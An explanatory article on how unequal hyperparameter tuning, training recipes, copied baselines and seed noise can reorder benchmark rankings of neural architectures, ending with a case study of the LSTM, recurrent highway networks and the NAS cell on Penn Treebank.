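# How hyperparameter tuning changes the ranking of neural architectures on benchmarks

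## What does a benchmark ranking of neural architectures compare?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a prediction by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. A network's architecture is the types of layers it contains and how they connect. Researchers usually argue for a new architecture by showing that it scores higher than older ones on a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset with a standard split into training and evaluation data, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by their scores. In MNIST, an early example, the problem is to identify a handwritten digit in a small grey image, and the metric is accuracy, the share of digits that a model gets right. The American defence research agency DARPA established this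 style of evaluation in the late 1980s to check whether the projects it funded were making progress.

An architecture's leaderboard score comes from one trained network, which also depends on many decisions besides the choice of architecture.

### From an architecture to a trained network

During training, an algorithm adjusts a network's weights, the numbers inside its layers, until the predictions fit the training data. A hyperparameter is a setting that the researcher chooses before training and that training does not change. Hyperparameters include the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, the dropout rate, which is the share of the network's units that training switches off at random, and usually the depth, or number of layers. A configuration assigns a value to every hyperparameter. A search space is the set of hyperparameters that a researcher varies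 and the values each may take.

A trial is one run of training and scoring a configuration. The tuning budget is the number of trials, or the computing time, that a researcher uses to look for a good configuration. Trials of the same configuration can give different results because the initial weights and the order of the training data are random. The seed, a number that starts the random-number generator, determines both.

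Benchmark rankings of neural architectures mostly compare model families. *On Network Design Spaces for Visual Recognition* (Radosavovic, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) defines a family as a large, possibly infinite, collection of related architectures that share some high-level structure or design principle. ResNets, for example, are a family of image networks with shortcut connections, which add the input of a group of layers to that group's output. One ResNet may have 20 layers and another 110. Google's tuning guide describes a family as a template that yields an architecture once someone fills in the hyperparameters, so choosing an "architecture" means choosing a set of models.

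Suppose a researcher uses a benchmark of small images to compare convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, with transformers, which cut the image into patches and combine information from all of them at once. The researcher tries three learning rates and two depths in each family and records the percentage accuracy on images kept out of training.

| Family | Depth | Learning rate 0.0001 | Learning rate 0.001 | Learning rate 0.01 |
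|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 6 | 84.9 | 88.4 | 87.5 |
| Convolutional | 12 | 85.6 | 89.1 | 87.0 |
| Transformer | 6 | 88.0 | 86.9 | 71.3 |
| Transformer | 12 | 90.6 | 87.4 | 52.4 |

### How a leaderboard number arises

The scores in the table are validation scores. Researchers use training data to set the weights, validation data to choose among configurations, and test data only for the final report. Validation and test data need to be separate because the highest of several validation scores is partly luck, as the winning configuration may happen to suit the validation images. For this reason, Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, insist on a third set of data for judging the model a search produces.

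*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) describes the common practice of training many configurations of each family, keeping the one with the best validation score, and comparing the test scores of those kept. In the example, the researcher keeps the 12-layer convolutional network with learning rate 0.001 and the 12-layer transformer with learning rate 0.0001, which might score 88.7 and 90.2 on the test images. The researcher puts those two scores on the leaderboard and leaves out the other ten trials.

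In symbols, let V(F, λ) be the validation score of family F after training with configuration λ. If a researcher runs n trials with configurations λ₁ to λₙ from a search space S, the best validation score is

best(F, S, n) = max { V(F, λ₁), V(F, λ₂), …, V(F, λₙ) }

and the leaderboard shows the test score of whichever configuration attains that maximum. The number therefore belongs to a family, a search space and a budget together. Remove depth 12 from the search space and the convolutional family leads on validation data, 88.4 to 88.0. Restore it, but give both families the single learning rate 0.001, and the convolutional family leads by 89.1 to 87.4. As for the budget, adding a trial to a search can raise the maximum or leave it alone, but can never lower it.

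Franceschi and colleagues attribute a simple classifier's near state-of-the-art accuracy partly to which hyperparameters were searched. In 2015, Yogatama and colleagues trained the classifier, a logistic regression with no hidden layers, to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of electronics. After a search over seven hyperparameters, it reached 91.56% accuracy, while two convolutional networks, then the state of the art, reached 91.58% and 92.22%. Four of the seven hyperparameters controlled how the program converted text into numerical features, such as the length of the word sequences it counted, and other researchers had fixed that step in advance.

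Some leaderboards now set rules for hyperparameter search. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), a benchmark for geospatial AI, allows at most 16 trials per dataset and permits selection only on the validation set. Entrants must then retrain the best configuration five times and score each result on the test set, which shows how much the score varies with the random seed. Without such a rule, entrants can train one configuration with several seeds and report only the best score, which makes each seed an extra trial. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) point out in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* that the developers of the language model BERT ran several random restarts on the smaller tasks of GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and kept the best.

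Fregonara and colleagues also observe that researchers often fail to keep validation and test data separate. The organisers of ImageNet, a large image benchmark, and of GLUE withhold the official test labels, so researchers commonly tune and report on the same public data. To measure the effect, Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 networks. They tested eight architectures on each of five benchmarks, with 30 runs per architecture and 30 random configurations per run. In every run they picked one configuration by validation score and another by test score. Picking by test score raised average accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and by roughly 1 to 1.6 points on a paraphrase task from GLUE. The order of the architectures stayed the same on three benchmarks. On each of the other two, one pair of neighbours in the ranking swapped places, with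 a gap far smaller than the variation between runs. This result is reassuring but limited, because every architecture in the experiment had the same number of random trials and the same access to the test data. A model tuned on test data still has an advantage over one tuned on validation data.

### Ways of searching

The maximum also depends on how the researcher picks the configurations. Grid search lists a few values for each hyperparameter and trains the architecture with every combination, as in the table above. The number of trials multiplies quickly, so five values for each of four hyperparameters require 625 trials.

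Random search draws each configuration independently from the search space. It tends to beat a grid when only a few hyperparameters matter, because each draw tries a new value of the important ones. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example with two hyperparameters, where only one affects the score and the good region covers 5% of that hyperparameter's range. A three-by-three grid tests only three values of it and has about a 15% chance of hitting the good region, while nine random draws have a chance of 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%.

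Adaptive search uses the finished trials to choose the next one. Its best-known form is Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model estimates the score of each untried configuration and the uncertainty of that estimate. The program then runs a configuration whose estimated score is either high or very uncertain.

In manual search, a person does this by judgement, changing the settings after each result. Dodge and colleagues call it the least reproducible method because different practitioners make different decisions.

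Manual search has also been very common. *Survey of machine learning experimental methods at NeurIPS2019 and ICLR2020*, which polled authors at two leading conferences, found that almost half of the empirical papers that tuned hyperparameters did so by hand, and that most of the automatic tuning was grid search. Authors typically tuned three to five hyperparameters and trained fewer than 50 models to do it. *Practitioner Motives to Use Different Hyperparameter Optimization Methods* (2022) found that practitioners used manual tuning most, ahead of Bayesian optimisation. Many rankings from those years must therefore depend on searches that nobody can repeat exactly.

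### Where architecture ends and tuning begins

The invented table treats depth as a hyperparameter, although depth is part of a network's structure. Radosavovic and colleagues also have to choose which parts of the structure to treat as hyperparameters. Their image networks consist of an opening layer, three stages of repeated blocks, and an output layer that averages the remaining features and converts them into class scores. They vary the number of blocks and the width of each stage but give every network the same form of output layer, so depth is a hyperparameter in their study and the output layer is part of the architecture. Another team could add several output layer designs to the search space.

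Mathematically, an architecture can be treated as another hyperparameter. Franceschi and colleagues illustrate random search with a draw that picks one of several complete architectures along with a learning rate and a dropout rate. *Towards Automated Deep Learning* (2018) argues that most search spaces in neural architecture search, the automatic design of networks, can be rewritten as ordinary hyperparameter spaces. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) goes further and attributes the habit of treating architecture as "given" and hyperparameters as "tuned" to the separation of two research communities rather than to any principle.

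To rank architectures, a researcher has to decide which choices are hyperparameters and which are part of the architecture, because the ranking compares architectures after maximising over their hyperparameters. If depth is treated as a hyperparameter, the table compares two architectures and the transformer ranks first. If depth is instead part of the architecture, there are four to compare, and the 6-layer transformer ranks last.

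Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* offers a workable way to classify hyperparameters according to the question being studied. A "scientific" hyperparameter is one whose effect the experimenter wants to measure. A "nuisance" hyperparameter must be tuned separately for each value of the scientific one for the comparison to be fair. A "fixed" hyperparameter stays constant, so the conclusion may not hold for its other values. If the question is whether more layers help, depth is scientific and the learning rate is a nuisance, since the best learning rate generally depends on the architecture.

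### Single scores, curves and distributions

Radosavovic and colleagues distinguish three ways of comparing families of networks. The first, used in early work on image recognition, compares the single best score from each family, often without regard to network size. In the second, used in later papers, researchers train a handful of networks of different sizes from each family, plot error against size, and prefer the family whose curve is lower throughout.

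A curve accounts for size but not for other differences, such as the training recipe, which covers the optimiser, schedule and other settings outside the architecture. Two ResNets show how much the recipe can matter. In the original publication, ResNet-56, with 0.86 million weights, had an error of 6.97% on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-110, with 1.73 million, had 6.61%. Radosavovic and colleagues trained both again with their own setup and obtained 6.22% and 5.91%. The smaller network in the new setup had a lower error than the larger one in the old, so a rival family plotted against the original curve would have been compared with a weaker baseline.

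They propose sampling many configurations from each family's search space, training them all, and comparing the distributions of errors, adjusted for differences in size. They estimate that this takes between 100 and 1,000 networks per family. The comparison shows how common good configurations are, which a single best score cannot show.

How common good configurations are matters more to a reader who wants a good score with little effort than to one who wants to know which family can reach the best score, given as much tuning as it needs. In the invented table, the transformer has the highest score, 90.6, but a researcher who could try only one configuration, picked at random, would expect 87.1 from the convolutional family and 79.4 from the transformer. Dodge and colleagues found a real example when they ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional network on a task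 of grading the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected best validation score for budgets of up to ten trials, and the convolutional network did for larger budgets. A plot of expected or median best score against the number of trials is called a tuning curve.

The question about the best reachable score takes more computation to answer, because the best validation score from a finite search is only a lower bound on the best score in the search space. Franceschi and colleagues consider a search in which three hyperparameters matter and each has good values over half its range. Such a search needs 23 random draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one configuration that is good in all three. If the good values fill only a quarter of each range, the same formula gives 191 draws, whereas authors at the two conferences typically ran fewer than 50 model fits.

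## How can unequal tuning produce a winner when neither family is better?

Here, two families count as equally good if a thorough search would reach the same best score in each. A benchmark can still rank one above the other because researchers stop searching long before that point. One family may get more trials, a grid of learning rates that happens to suit it, or a stronger training recipe. Researchers may take the other family's score from an old paper.

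### More trials for one family

Suppose a researcher runs n trials of family A and m trials of family B, and the scores of both families come from the same distribution, independently and without ties. Put all n + m scores in one list. Nothing distinguishes one trial from another, so each has the same probability, 1/(n + m), of being the highest. B wins if the highest score belongs to one of its m trials, and therefore

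P(B wins) = m / (n + m)

With equal tuning budgets, one family still finishes ahead, but it is equally likely to be A or B. If A gets 20 trials and B gets 80, B finishes ahead 80% of the time.

Radosavovic and colleagues ran this comparison with real networks. They trained 25,000 ResNets from a single search space on CIFAR-10, then randomly drew 100 as a baseline and 1,000 as a new model. They repeated the draw 5,000 times. The larger group had the lower minimum error in 90% of the repetitions, often by a large margin, although a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on all the errors found no difference between the groups. The formula gives 1,000/1,100, or 90.9%.

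Only the ratio of the budgets affects the probability of winning, so 100 trials against 10 give the same odds as 1,000 against 100. The expected gap between the two families' best scores also depends on how scores are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, the expected best of 10 trials lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. A tenfold advantage therefore produces a gap of about 1.0 standard deviation at the smaller budgets and 0.7 at the larger ones, so raising both budgets in proportion narrows the gap slowly.

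The formula describes random search, but people rarely search that way. Extra trials may help more than the formula implies if a researcher learns from each result, and will help less if the researcher keeps trying near-copies of the same configuration. Radosavovic and colleagues note that papers rarely report how many configurations the authors tried, so readers usually cannot check either way.

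This kind of selection also occurs on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the organisers let a few companies test several variants in private and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If the scores of those variants and of a rival's single entry were independent draws from one distribution, the best of the 27 would beat the rival 27 times in 28. Variants from one company are surely more alike than that, so the true advantage was probably smaller. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

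### A grid that misses the good settings

Equal numbers of trials do not guarantee equal tuning. Researchers usually space learning rates by factors, such as 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, which are one decade (a factor of ten) apart. Suppose a family trains well only when the learning rate lies in a window w decades wide, and the grid points are s decades apart. Suppose also that the grid is placed at random and extends well beyond both ends of the window.

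Measure the distance from the lower edge of the window up to the next grid point. That distance is equally likely to be anything between 0 and s, and the grid hits the window if the distance is no more than w. So

P(hit) = min(1, w/s)

Suppose the grid spacing s is 1 decade and two families have the same best score. The tolerant family has a window 1.5 decades wide, so its highest good learning rate is about 32 times its lowest, and the grid always hits the window. The sensitive family has a window 0.25 decades wide, a factor of about 1.8, and the grid hits it only 25% of the time. If both families reach 90% accuracy inside their windows and 80% outside, the tolerant family wins 75% of comparisons by ten points and ties the rest.

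Halving the grid spacing raises the sensitive family's chance to 50%, and a spacing of 0.25 decades guarantees that a learning rate falls within its window, but covering three decades then takes 13 learning rates instead of 4. If a family is equally sensitive to a second hyperparameter, and the two grids are positioned independently, the chance on the coarse grid falls to one in sixteen. Such narrow windows occur in practice, for example in some state-space models, a family of networks for long sequences.

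In real studies, researchers tend to centre a grid on values that worked before, which helps whichever family those values came from. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) instead treat the position as a source of chance variation. They moved each end of a grid at random by up to half a step, ran 20 searches of up to 200 trials on each of several tasks, and did the same with random search and Bayesian optimisation. On average, choosing hyperparameters by these methods added about as much variance to the final score as the random initial weights did. The effect was modest, but they had taken care to choose ranges that contained the best known values. Researchers who use a three-point grid for an unfamiliar architecture cannot be sure that its range contains good values.

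### Different training recipes

A recipe includes decisions that researchers often leave out of the search, such as how long to train and how to distort the training images. Radosavovic and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 errors of ResNet-110, DARTS and a ResNeXt under different recipes. A ResNeXt is a relative of ResNet whose blocks process their channels in separate groups. DARTS repeats a building block that Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, found by automatic search.

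| Network | Weights (millions) | Published error (%) | Default recipe (%) | Enhanced recipe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 | 6.61 | 5.91 | 3.65 |
| ResNeXt | 2.5 | none | 4.90 | 2.75 |
| DARTS | 3.4 | 2.83 | 5.21 | 2.63 |

The default recipe trains for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) with standard image distortions. The enhanced recipe, which Liu and colleagues used for DARTS, trains for 600 epochs, attaches an extra classifier partway through the network, blanks out a random square of each training image, and switches off random paths between layers.

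DARTS beats ResNet-110 by 3.78 percentage points in published error. Under the enhanced recipe, the gap is 1.02 points, so almost three quarters of the apparent advantage came from the recipe. Some of the rest may come from size, since DARTS has twice as many weights.

ResNeXt leads DARTS by 0.31 points under the default recipe and trails it by 0.12 under the enhanced one. Both networks improve by more than two points under the enhanced recipe, but DARTS gains 0.43 points more. The enhanced recipe may suit DARTS better, since it came from the DARTS experiments.

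However, the last gap is small: 0.12 points is 12 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) trained 32 random architectures from the DARTS search space with two seeds each. An architecture's accuracy differed between seeds by 0.13 points on average and by up to 0.39. A gap of 0.12 is therefore about what a new seed alone would produce. Radosavovic and colleagues generally trained each network once, so the result gives no reason to prefer DARTS to ResNeXt.

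Even the 0.31-point lead under the default recipe could be due to chance. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, measured a standard deviation of 0.15 points for a ResNet whose average error, 5.6%, was close to those in the default column. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of 0.15 × √2, or 0.21 points, and a gap of 0.31 or more in either direction would arise by chance about one time in seven. The table is good evidence that a shared recipe shrinks the gap between ResNet-110 and DARTS, but much weaker evidence that ResNeXt and DARTS really swap ranks.

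Other experiments confirm that the training recipe can matter more than the architecture. Yang and colleagues trained eight random architectures from the DARTS search space with a range of recipes, and average accuracy on CIFAR-10 differed by more than three points between the plainest recipe and the most elaborate. In a separate comparison of eight automatic search methods on CIFAR-10, the best method improved on random architectures from its own search space by only 0.69 points.

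*ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) raised the ImageNet accuracy of an unmodified ResNet-50 from 75.3% under the original training recipe to 80.4%. The new recipe changed the optimiser, the loss function and the image distortions, and lengthened training from 90 epochs to 600. A new architecture with 78% accuracy would have comfortably beaten the ResNet-50 trained with the original recipe but lost to the same network trained with the new one.

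Training both families with the same recipe can still favour one of them. Wightman and colleagues treat accuracy as a function of the architecture, the training recipe and measurement noise, and the recipe that maximises it for one architecture may not do so for another. For example, they found that ResNet-50 beat DeiT-S, a small image transformer, under the recipe they had developed for ResNet-50, but lost to it under the recipe developed for DeiT-S. Ideally, each architecture would be trained with its own best recipe, but they consider this unrealistic given limited time and computing power.

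Researchers also can't assume that an elaborate recipe helps on every dataset. *NASTransfer* (2020) reports that a similar set of enhancements improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but lowered DARTS's accuracy on ImageNet from 72.03% to 69.13%. A team that carried the recipe over from CIFAR to ImageNet would have put its own network at a disadvantage.

### Old scores and new models

Retraining every competing model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers copy baseline scores from earlier papers. A copied score reflects the recipe, search space and tuning budget used at the time, while the new model benefits from later improvements in training. Wightman and colleagues regard this as the usual way of comparing image architectures. They found published ResNet-50 accuracies ranging from 75.2% to 79.5%, so an author could cite a source for almost any baseline in that range.

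A score copied from another paper can also make an architecture look better than it would under the same training setup as its rival. Liu and colleagues compared DARTS, which had an error of 2.83%, with NASNet-A, another automatically designed network, which had a published error of 2.65%. When they retrained a slightly smaller NASNet-A in their own setup, its error was also 2.83%, which tied it with DARTS.

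The best-documented case of copied baselines comes from recommender systems, where the baseline was matrix factorisation, which is not a neural network. It predicts a person's rating of a film by giving each person and each film a list of numbers and multiplying the lists together. For five years, papers on the MovieLens 10M benchmark reported steady progress over this method. Rendle, Zhang and Koren (2019), in *On the Difficulty of Evaluating Baselines*, carefully reran it. Earlier papers had reported a prediction error of 0.8197 for one version, but in the rerun it reached 0.7633, slightly below the 0.7634 of the best newer method.

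Rendle and colleagues doubt that a routine hyperparameter search would have prevented this. Search spaces often leave out decisions such as whether to centre the data, when to stop training or how to set the initial weights. An expert in the method makes these choices without thinking them worth mentioning, and an outsider may not know they exist. The rerun removes the evidence that the newer methods were better, but it does not prove that matrix factorisation is best, because the newer methods might also improve with better tuning, as Rendle and colleagues acknowledge.

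Contestants in the Netflix Prize, a contest for predicting film ratings that ended in 2009, had a reason to improve old methods because they were judged only on prediction error. They gradually lowered the error of plain matrix factorisation from 0.9094 to 0.8985. This improvement was slightly larger than the leading entry's between the progress prizes of 2007 and 2008, when its error fell from 0.8712 to 0.8616. Academic authors have less incentive to make such improvements, since a better result from an old method is seldom enough for a publishable paper.

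Weak baselines appear to remain common in graph learning, which trains networks on data such as molecules and social networks. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers. In 67.1% of the papers analysed, at least one result was significantly worse than a value that another paper had already published for the same method. In 38.5% of these cases, the better value was at least halfway from the worse result to the best result on the dataset.

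These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Ritzert compares each result with the best of all published values for the method, and the best of many values is partly luck, for the same reason that the m/(n + m) formula holds. A long results table also has many chances to include one weak entry, and Ritzert did not correct for multiple comparisons. Some of the better values may come from different evaluation rules, which the extraction cannot always detect. Even so, lucky seeds are unlikely to explain so many cases in which a baseline moves halfway to the top.

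Authors who run their own baselines can still favour the new model unintentionally. They train it repeatedly during development to fix problems, and count none of those runs as tuning. Suppose a team trains its model 180 times during development and then gives the model and the baseline 20 random trials each. The paper can truthfully report equal tuning budgets, but the new model has had 200 runs and the baseline 20. If both families have the same score distribution and the team keeps its best configuration from any stage, the new model wins with probability 200/220, or 91%. Earlier work on the baseline offsets this advantage only if the baseline's good settings carry over to the new task.

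*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) describes how researchers can tune unequally in good faith. They may pick a learning-rate schedule because it works well with the new technique, and never find out whether it suits the baseline. The paper adds that the least careful experiments take the least effort and tend to give the most impressive results. It is about comparing optimisers, where it considers weak baselines a worse problem than in comparisons of models on a single task.

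In the extreme case, the baseline gets no tuning at all. In image classification with small training sets, authors often tune their proposed method but leave the baseline on defaults that suit large datasets. *Tune It or Don't Use It* (2021) reports that a tuned plain baseline beat the published baselines by about 12, 6 and 18 percentage points on three tasks. These margins are approximate because the training images were not exactly the same as in the earlier papers, but differences between random samples of images would hardly account for all of them.

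Readers can rarely tell how much a baseline was tuned. *Investigating Reproducibility in Deep Learning-Based Software Fault Prediction* (2024) examined papers on neural networks for finding bugs in code. Of these papers, 73% discussed tuning the proposed model, but 78% gave no information about tuning the baselines. Some authors may have tuned their baselines without reporting it.

An independent retest sometimes shows how much a model's score depended on its inventors' effort. *Advancing Open and Reproducible Relational Learning* (2026) describes RelArena-α, a benchmark that gives every method for learning from linked database tables the same tuning procedure. On it, the graph network RelGNN lost nearly 450 Elo points compared with its inventors' results, while the older GraphSAGE gained moderately. Elo is a rating based on pairwise wins, and on the standard scale a 450-point lead corresponds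 to winning about 93% of pairings. The paper attributes most of RelGNN's loss to tuning, but says that the benchmark's standard budget may be too small for the model's huge search space. RelGNN also had to be reimplemented, which could account for some of the difference. The inventors' comparison may therefore have tuned RelGNN's rivals too little, while the new one may have tuned RelGNN too little.

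### Seed noise

Two families with the same number of trials, equally suitable grids and equally good recipes will still rarely get identical scores, because of seed noise. Jordan trained one ResNet configuration on CIFAR-10 60,000 times, changing only the random seed. The best run scored 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst. Almost all of this gap came from which images happened to be in the test set. When Jordan split the test images into halves, the quarter of runs that did best on one half scored only 0.02 points above the average on the other.

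When architectures are close in quality, noise of this size can reorder them. Yang and colleagues ranked 32 architectures under each of two seeds. The correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.48, so about a quarter of all pairs changed order.

Seed noise favours neither family on average, and averaging repeated runs reduces it. The mean of k runs has a standard deviation √k times smaller than that of a single run, so 25 runs would reduce Jordan's standard deviation of 0.15 points to 0.03. Repetition does not correct unequal tuning. If a grid misses a family's window, training the grid's best configuration with 25 seeds gives a more precise estimate of that configuration's score, but the score is still lower than the family could reach with better tuning.

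A significance test based on repeated runs has the same limitation. Rendle and colleagues point out that many of the MovieLens papers reported standard deviations, and that the differences between methods were usually statistically significant. One paper gave a standard deviation of 0.0004 for the version of matrix factorisation that Rendle and colleagues later improved by 0.056, which is 140 times as large.

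## Did newer recurrent networks beat the LSTM at language modelling?

Recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced in most language models, process a text one word at a time and carry a list of numbers, called the state, from each word to the next. By the mid-2010s the usual choice was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. In 2016 two newer designs beat it on the main benchmark, but in 2017 a team at DeepMind tuned all three and found that the LSTM did best.

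The benchmark was Penn Treebank, about a million words of Wall Street Journal articles in lower case, without punctuation and with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The network has to predict each word from the words before it. Its score is the perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of words in the test text and p is the probability the network gave to the word that came next. A network that gave every correct word a probability of 1/60 would have a perplexity of 60, so lower is better.

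### The LSTM and its two challengers

An LSTM layer has a memory c and an output h. At each word it computes a proposed update j and three gates, f, i and o, whose values lie between 0 and 1:

cₜ = fₜ × cₜ₋₁ + iₜ × jₜ

hₜ = oₜ × tanh(cₜ)

The forget gate f controls how much of the old memory stays, the input gate i controls how much of the update enters, and the output gate o controls how much of the memory reaches the output. Researchers often stack several LSTM layers, each with its own memory.

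Zilly, Srivastava and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Highway Networks*, proposed a network, the RHN, that has one state and revises it several times per word. If s is the state, u a proposed new value and g a gate, revision number ℓ is

s(ℓ) = g(ℓ) × u(ℓ) + (1 − g(ℓ)) × s(ℓ−1)

A recurrent highway network that revises its state only once per word is essentially a simple LSTM. Zilly and colleagues reported that increasing the revisions from one to ten, with the same number of weights, lowered perplexity from 90.6 to 65.4. But they trained all the networks with the same hyperparameters, then reduced the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) for the best ten-revision network. A one-layer LSTM later reached 59.6 with fewer weights, so unsuitable hyperparameters probably explain much of the one-revision network's high perplexity.

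Zoph and Le (2016) found the other newer network by automatic search. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, they trained one network to propose formulas for the recurrent cell, the part that updates the state. They trained a small language model with each proposed cell for 35 epochs and used its validation perplexity as feedback. The search could evaluate up to 15,000 cells, all with the same hyperparameters. They then ran a grid search over learning rate, initial weights, dropout rates and learning-rate schedule for the best cell, called the NAS cell. Language models with this cell reached a test perplexity of 64.0 with 25 million weights and 62.4 with 54 million.

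Zoph and Le took the LSTM scores in their Penn Treebank comparison from earlier papers, where the best LSTMs had perplexities of 69.0 with 28 million weights and 68.5 with 51 million. When they trained an LSTM themselves, on a version of the task that predicts characters instead of words, the new cell had only a small lead, with 1.228 bits per character against the LSTM's 1.243. Bits per character is the average of −log₂ p over the characters, where p is the probability the model assigns to each character. As with perplexity, lower is better.

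### The retest

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, gave the networks fixed budgets of 10 and 24 million weights. The larger budget is close to the size of the published RHN and the smaller NAS network. Within each budget, the tuner could vary how the weights were divided between the recurrent cells and the embeddings, the tables that turn words into lists of numbers.

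Their search space contained the learning rate, the weight decay, this division of weights, and separate dropout rates for the input, the state and the output. Stacked LSTMs also had a dropout rate between layers. A Bayesian optimiser chose the configurations and ran until the results seemed to stop improving, which took about 1,500 trials for a four-layer LSTM.

| Network | Published perplexity | Weights (millions) | Perplexity after retuning, 24 million weights |
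|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 28 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 24 | 62.2 |
| NAS cell | 64.0 | 25 | 59.7 |

All three networks improved on their published scores. The LSTM improved by 10.7 points and moved from last place to first, while the NAS cell improved by 4.3 and the RHN by 3.2. Even the one-layer LSTM with 10 million weights scored 59.6 (lower is better), compared with the published 62.4 for a NAS network more than five times its size.

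The LSTM's lead over the RHN is more secure than its lead over the NAS cell. Melis and colleagues tried LSTMs with one, two and four layers but only one depth of each rival. At 24 million weights, the three LSTMs scored 59.5, 59.6 and 58.3, so even the weakest beat the RHN by 2.6 points. But the one-layer LSTM beat the NAS cell by only 0.2 points. Only the four-layer LSTM clearly beat the NAS cell, so that win depends on the LSTM having been tried at more depths.

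Melis and colleagues also measured the effect of not retuning hyperparameters on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles about twice the size of Penn Treebank. Earlier researchers had usually reused their Penn Treebank settings for it.

| Network | 10 million weights | 24 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer LSTM, settings from Penn Treebank | 83.2 | 76.3 |
| One-layer LSTM, retuned | 69.1 | 65.9 |
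| RHN, retuned | 79.5 | 75.6 |

With 10 million weights, the LSTM loses to the RHN by 3.7 points under the borrowed settings and beats it by 10.4 after retuning. Both comparisons use the same architectures and number of weights, so the reversal comes entirely from the hyperparameters.

The third dataset, Enwik8, consists of the first 100 million characters of a Wikipedia download. The LSTM and the RHN tied at both sizes, scoring 1.31 bits per character with 27 million weights and 1.30 with 46 million. Neither matched the 1.27 that Zilly and colleagues had published for their larger RHN. Melis and colleagues could train for only 14 epochs, about a tenth as many as in the original work, and they attribute the shortfall to this. Because both networks were undertrained, their tie is weak evidence that the architectures are equally good.

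### Checks for luck

After 1,500 trials, the best score could be partly due to luck, so Melis and colleagues retrained the best configurations from scratch with new seeds. Scores varied by about 0.4 perplexity points on Penn Treebank and 0.5 on WikiText-2. Runs with the same seed varied almost as much, because the graphics processor does not always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding errors.

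The validation perplexities the tuner found were about one standard deviation better than the average of the reruns, so luck had helped only a little. The gap between validation and test scores was also stable, adding at most 0.3 points of variation. Melis and colleagues therefore concluded that a difference of 1.0 is robust for networks trained this way. The LSTM's leads of 3.9 points over the RHN and 1.4 over the NAS cell both exceed this threshold.

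The threshold does not account for the chance that the tuner missed a better region for one of the networks. Melis and colleagues acknowledged this uncertainty and addressed it only by running the tuner for a long time. They also varied the settings of the four-layer LSTM around its best configuration, within 15–25% of each hyperparameter's range. The vast majority of these nearby configurations came within 3.0 points of the best, so good performance was not limited to a single configuration.

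Melis and colleagues used the same result to estimate how many trials a grid search would need. A grid fine enough to land in that region would need about five values for each of six hyperparameters. They give this as 6⁵, or nearly 8,000 trials, but the correct figure is 5⁶ = 15,625, roughly ten times what the tuner used. Even then, the grid would guarantee only a score within about 3 points of the best, which is too wide a margin to tell whether the LSTM or the NAS cell is better.

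### Did the set-up favour the LSTM?

Melis and colleagues concede that their set-up may have favoured LSTMs. They think it more likely that the RHN gained less from retuning because its inventors had already tuned it more, which they call nearly unavoidable when developing a new model. This explanation is plausible but hard to check, because Zilly and colleagues published the settings of their Penn Treebank network but not how many configurations they had tried.

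The reply also explains only part of the result. Earlier tuning of the RHN would account for its smaller gain, but not for its worse final score after a long search on both networks. The search settings may have contributed to that score. The RHN had five steps per word, although Zilly and colleagues had found ten to be best. A different form of dropout on the state also lowered the RHN's perplexity from 62.2 to 61.0, but that is still 2.7 points behind the best LSTM, so the choice of dropout accounts for less than a third of the gap.

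Melis and colleagues used a slightly non-standard LSTM. They capped the input gate at 1 − f, where f is the forget gate's value, which keeps the values in memory between −1 and 1. Without the cap, the four-layer LSTM scored 61.3, behind the NAS cell and about level with the improved RHN. But the one-layer LSTM with 10 million weights scored 58.9 without the cap, better than either rival with 24 million. So an ordinary LSTM could still come first, though with one layer instead of four.

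Merity, Keskar and Socher (2017), in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models*, provide stronger evidence on this point, because they worked independently and used a standard LSTM without the cap. Their three-layer network reached a perplexity of 57.3 on Penn Treebank with 24 million weights and 65.8 on WikiText-2 with 33 million. They found their settings by trial and error, kept nearly all of them for both datasets, and used a different optimiser from the DeepMind team. Although the two teams' methods had little in common, their LSTM scores differed by only about a point.

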